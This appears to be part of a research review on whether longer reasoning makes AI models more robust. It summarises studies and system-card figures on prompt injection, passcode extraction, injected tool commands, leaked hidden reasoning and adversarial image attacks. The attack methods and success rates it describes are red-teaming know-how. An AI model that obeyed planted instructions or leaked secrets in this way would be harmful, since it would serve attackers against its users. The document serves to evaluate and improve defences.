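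### Twelve open models with a token budget

In July 2025, Wu and colleagues published similar tests on 12 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of each reasoning chain, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a chain reached its limit, they ended it and prompted the model for its final answer. If the model tried to stop earlier, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

The prompt-injection test used 500 prompts, each with a task, some data and an unrelated question hidden in the data. For example, a model might have to explain a statute whose text ends with a question about what books are made of. The model passes if it ignores the question. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, passed about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. With longer reasoning, it also protected a secret passcode in its prompt from attackers more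 often, with its success rate rising from about 60% to 80%.

Refusal of harmful requests hardly changed, with Qwen3-8B refusing about 70% of them at every limit. Wu and colleagues suggest that such requests are too ambiguous for more reasoning to settle. The harmful requests also came without a stated rule, whereas the prompts in the injection and extraction tests stated the rule the model had to follow. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the injection gain to the prompt stating the rule. Zaremba and colleagues similarly claim only that reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already knows.

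The comparison keeps the model and the attack prompts fixed and scores the final answer. However, the prompts came from existing datasets, and no attacker adapted them to these models or to longer reasoning chains. The 75% is therefore an upper bound on QwQ-32B's robustness to planted questions, and the true figure may be much lower.

The low end of the range is also doubtful. A model that normally reasons for thousands of tokens but is cut off after 100 may do worse than one that answers directly. Some of the rise from 35% could therefore come from undoing the harm of the early cutoff. To separate this effect from the benefit of longer reasoning, an evaluator would also have to test the model with no reasoning chain and with one of its usual length.

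### Counting the chain as output

Wu and colleagues then scored the reasoning chains themselves, counting a chain as a failure if it contained the forbidden content, whatever the final answer was. By this measure, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. For passcodes it fell by about 60 points, and on harmful requests the models' scores dropped by 20% to 40%.

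This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because it treats the reasoning chain as the output, whereas they treated the final answer as the output. A model might write in its chain that the data contains a question about books, that the answer is "paper", and that it should leave this out. If the final answer leaves it out, the answer passes the earlier test, but the chain fails this one because it contains "paper".

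Which function to use depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike a leaked passcode, text planted in a reasoning chain does little harm if the attacker wants to change the final result. Hiding the chain reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since participants in a public contest extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each.

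Wu and colleagues offer an argument for why longer chains must be riskier. Suppose that every token has a probability of at least $p$ of being a bad one, whatever came before it. The probability that a chain of $L$ tokens contains at least one bad token is then at least

$$1-(1-p)^L,$$

which approaches 1 as the chain grows. The risk can't fall as a given chain gets longer, but how fast it rises depends entirely on $p$. If $p$ is one in a billion, 16,000 tokens guarantee a risk of only 0.0016%.

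The figures for R1-Qwen-14B allow a rough check on whether the risk per token is constant. If 90% of chains are clean after 100 tokens, the average risk is about 0.1% per token. At that constant rate, $0.9^{160}$ of chains, or about five in 100 million, would still be clean after 16,000 tokens. The measured share was below 20%. If it was just below, the average risk per token over the remaining 15,900 tokens was about a tenth of the average over the first 100.

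So the risk varies, and it is probably concentrated in certain prompts and in the places where the model restates what the prompt contains. The argument gets the general direction right for readable chains, but developers can't use its formula to predict how much safety they lose by doubling the length of the reasoning.

A hidden chain can also matter when a model calls outside tools from it. Wu and colleagues told models that they could call tools by writing a marked command in the chain, and then planted malicious instructions in the data. The robustness of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% with 100 tokens of reasoning to about 87% with 8,000. The models couldn't call tools while reasoning, so the test only simulates the danger. A chain of 100 tokens leaves little room for a command, which probably explains some of the perfect score.

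### Reasoning about attacked images

Zaremba and colleagues found much less benefit with images. They tested a version of o1 that accepts images on the Attack-Bard dataset, 200 photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool other systems. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attack still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest compute level shown, down from 46%.

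In a vision-language model, an encoder network processes the picture, and the language model reasons about the encoder's output. If an attack corrupts that output, more reasoning may not help. McDonald and colleagues illustrate this with an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA-v1.5 described it as a person swimming. Given only this description, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the label "seashore" both with little reasoning and with a lot. A model with extensive adversarial training instead described a black bird that might be a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning and the coot with more.

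McDonald and colleagues propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). Under this hypothesis, extra computation protects a model more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to what the model saw in training. Adversarial training should therefore make later reasoning more useful. They tested this on three versions of LLaVA: the original; FARE, whose encoder had light adversarial training; and Delta2, which had adversarial training throughout.

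#### A security instruction

One test used a photograph with an insult written on it. The attacker altered the pixels by up to 16/255, using 300 steps of projected gradient descent, to make the model repeat the insult. McDonald and colleagues ran the attack with and without an instruction that text in the image must not influence the answer. The table gives the attacker's final loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to repeat the insult.

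| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

Only the most robust model gained from the instruction, as the hypothesis predicts. The attack used exact gradients and was equally strong in both columns. But the gain depended on an unusual setup in which the experimenters wrote the start of the model's reply, a correct description of the picture. Without that opening, the instruction had little effect on any of the models. With random tokens in place of the description, Delta2's loss rose only from 11.3 to 12.3.

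McDonald and colleagues explain that a model following the instruction can stop after a correct description, which makes any further text unlikely. In a deployed system, nobody writes that description. The attack on Delta2 also failed both with and without the instruction, and a higher loss in a failed attack doesn't establish a larger margin. The model also did no extra reasoning here.

#### Repeated text

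The next test varied the computation, but still not through reasoning. In one example, the picture shows a football and the attacker wants the answer "cube". The prompt includes a sentence describing the ball as round and an instruction to trust that sentence if it conflicts with the picture. McDonald and colleagues repeated the sentence up to five times and averaged the number of attack steps needed over twelve such cases.

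At a perturbation budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the number of steps the attack needed to break Delta2 from 25.4 to 63.2. The number rose from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE and from 6.2 to 7.4 for the original LLaVA. At 16/255, it rose from 18.8 to 27.2 for FARE, while the attack didn't break Delta2 within 100 steps. Both results fit the hypothesis, since a smaller perturbation leaves the picture closer to FARE's training data.

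However, the repeated sentence contains the correct answer, and a defender who already knew the answer wouldn't need the model to look at the picture. As a control, McDonald and colleagues repeated random tokens on one image. Delta2's count rose irregularly from 15.5 to 27.5, so the content of the sentence seems to matter. The number of steps still measures effort, since an attack that succeeds after 63 steps has found a fooling input within the budget, just like one that succeeds after 25.

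The pictures are better evidence that Delta2 has a large margin. To make it answer "cube", the attack had to give the ball a visibly cube-like shape, and the shape was more convincing when the prompt contained the sentence. The original LLaVA gave the wrong answer to a picture where the ball was still round. If an attack has to change what the picture shows, a defense has little left to improve.

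#### Chain of thought on Attack-Bard

McDonald and colleagues used Attack-Bard again, this time with real chains of reasoning. They asked models to classify each picture either immediately or after writing a description. The last column of the table is accuracy on clean pictures minus accuracy on attacked ones.

| Model | Clean: direct / with chain | Attacked: direct / with chain | Lost to the attack: direct / with chain |
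|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% / 82.0% | 38.0% / 44.5% | 31.5 / 37.5 |
| FARE | 61.5% / 71.0% | 56.0% / 65.5% | 5.5 / 5.5 |
| Delta2 | 62.0% / 72.5% | 62.0% / 73.0% | 0.0 / −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% / 68.5% | 27.0% / 27.5% | 36.5 / 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% / 67.5% | 13.0% / 18.0% | 44.0 / 49.5 |

The paper counts a gain as significant if chance would produce it less than 1% of the time, and only FARE and Delta2 gained significantly on attacked pictures. The gains of LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B would have passed the more common 5% threshold. The paper tests each model's gain separately, but the hypothesis is about the difference between models, which is harder to establish with 200 pictures.

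Reasoning did not noticeably reduce the accuracy lost to the attack in any model. With reasoning, FARE and Delta2 gained about ten points on attacked and clean pictures alike, so their higher robust accuracy comes from better classification in general. Delta2 was as accurate on the attacked pictures as on the clean ones even without a chain, so testing whether reasoning protects it would require an attacker to compute new pictures against Delta2 and its chain together.

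#### A retrained encoder

The most direct test used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a vision-language model trained to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues gave its encoder light adversarial training without changing the language part. They then made the original and retrained versions reason for set numbers of tokens, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Longer reasoning improved the original's accuracy on attacked pictures only a little, but improved the retrained version's significantly. This supports the claim that reasoning needs a usable description of the picture.

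McDonald and colleagues' results don't support a rule that more robust models always gain more from longer reasoning. They retrained the encoder several times with different perturbation sizes. With smaller perturbations, the model started with higher accuracy on attacked pictures, lost accuracy on clean ones and gained less from reasoning. They suggest that training had already produced most of the possible gain. Their main result used a model saved halfway through one of these runs.

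The attacked pictures also came from other systems, and nobody attacked the new encoder and the reasoning as one function. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Get RICH or Die Scaling* advises developers to combine adversarial training with extra computation at test time. That seems reasonable, but the size of the benefit against an attacker who targets the whole model is unknown.

### Thinking switched on and off in 2026 models

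Newer evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) report how often prompt injection succeeds with and without extended thinking, a setting that makes Claude models reason before they answer.

The tests cover writing code, operating a computer through its screen, and using a web browser. For the first two, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that combines search with reinforcement learning, and gave it 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser tests, the attacker had ten attempts. Anthropic used an in-house automated attacker for the browser tests in the February card and attacks by professional red-teamers for those in the July card.

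Each cell in the table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded, first with thinking on and then with it off, before Anthropic added any separate filters. The first three rows come from the February card and the others from the July card. The tests changed between cards, so the useful comparison is between the two numbers in each cell.

| Model | Coding: on / off | Computer use: on / off | Browser: on / off |
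|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% / 31.6% | 41.8% / 19.0% | 20.45% / 16.23% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.3% / 0.7% | 28.0% / 35.4% | 6.40% / 5.06% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 17.8% / 20.0% | 0.29% / 0.49% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 17.44% | 7.14% / 6.21% | 31.5% / 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.29% | 2.25% / 6.04% | 0.93% / 1.01% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.41% | 0.54% / 0.39% | 3.70% / 4.30% |

Thinking lowered the attack's success in nine cells, raised it in eight and made no difference in one. Some of the differences are too small to mean anything. Opus 5's computer-use figures, for instance, correspond to about 15 and 11 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario.

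Other differences are large, and for Opus 4.8 they go in both directions. With thinking on, the coding attack succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios, down from 38 without it, but the browser attacks succeeded in 81 of 129, up from 60. Differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. The effect of thinking on this model's robustness depends on the task and the attack.

In another example from the February card, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time against Opus 4.6 with thinking and 14.8% without. The benchmark used injections that had already worked against several models. Anthropic says that thinking had made earlier Claude models more robust, and that this reversal didn't appear in the card's other tests. That is true for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both did worse with thinking in the card's browser test.

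Repeated attempts reduce the benefit of thinking, as they did with the human red-teamers. In the computer-use test, thinking lowered the success rate of a single attempt against Opus 4.6 from 20.0% to 17.8%. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios with thinking and 85.7% without, which match 11 and 12 of 14 scenarios.

These comparisons come close to what an evaluator needs, because each pair of figures describes the same model and an attack counts as successful only if the complete system does what the attacker wanted. However, the attacks may not have been equally strong. In the July coding test, the evaluators used Gray Swan's attacker on new models after it had practised on earlier ones. If it had practised mostly against one thinking setting, the other setting would look safer than it is. The computer-use attacker practised directly on the test scenarios,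 and there thinking made almost no difference for Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. An on-off comparison also can't show what happens as the amount of reasoning increases.

The choice of model mattered far more than the thinking setting. The coding attack's success rate fell from 7.03% on Opus 4.8 to 0.56% on Opus 5 with thinking on, and from 17.44% to 0.41% with thinking off. Turning thinking on changed each model's rate by less than a factor of three.

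It is hard to check whether other companies' models behave the same way. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that other developers' cards, unlike Anthropic's, don't break prompt-injection results down by kind of work.

Independent tests have so far looked only at whether attacks succeed. Willison (2026) describes on his blog a public challenge in which people tried to extract a secret from an assistant running on Opus 4.6, whose prompt included rules against obeying instructions in emails. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the success rate would almost certainly be below 0.05%. A more skilled attacker could do better, though, and Willison warns that the result guarantees nothing. To learn what the reasoning contributed, the organisers would have to let the same people attack the same assistant with its thinking turned off.
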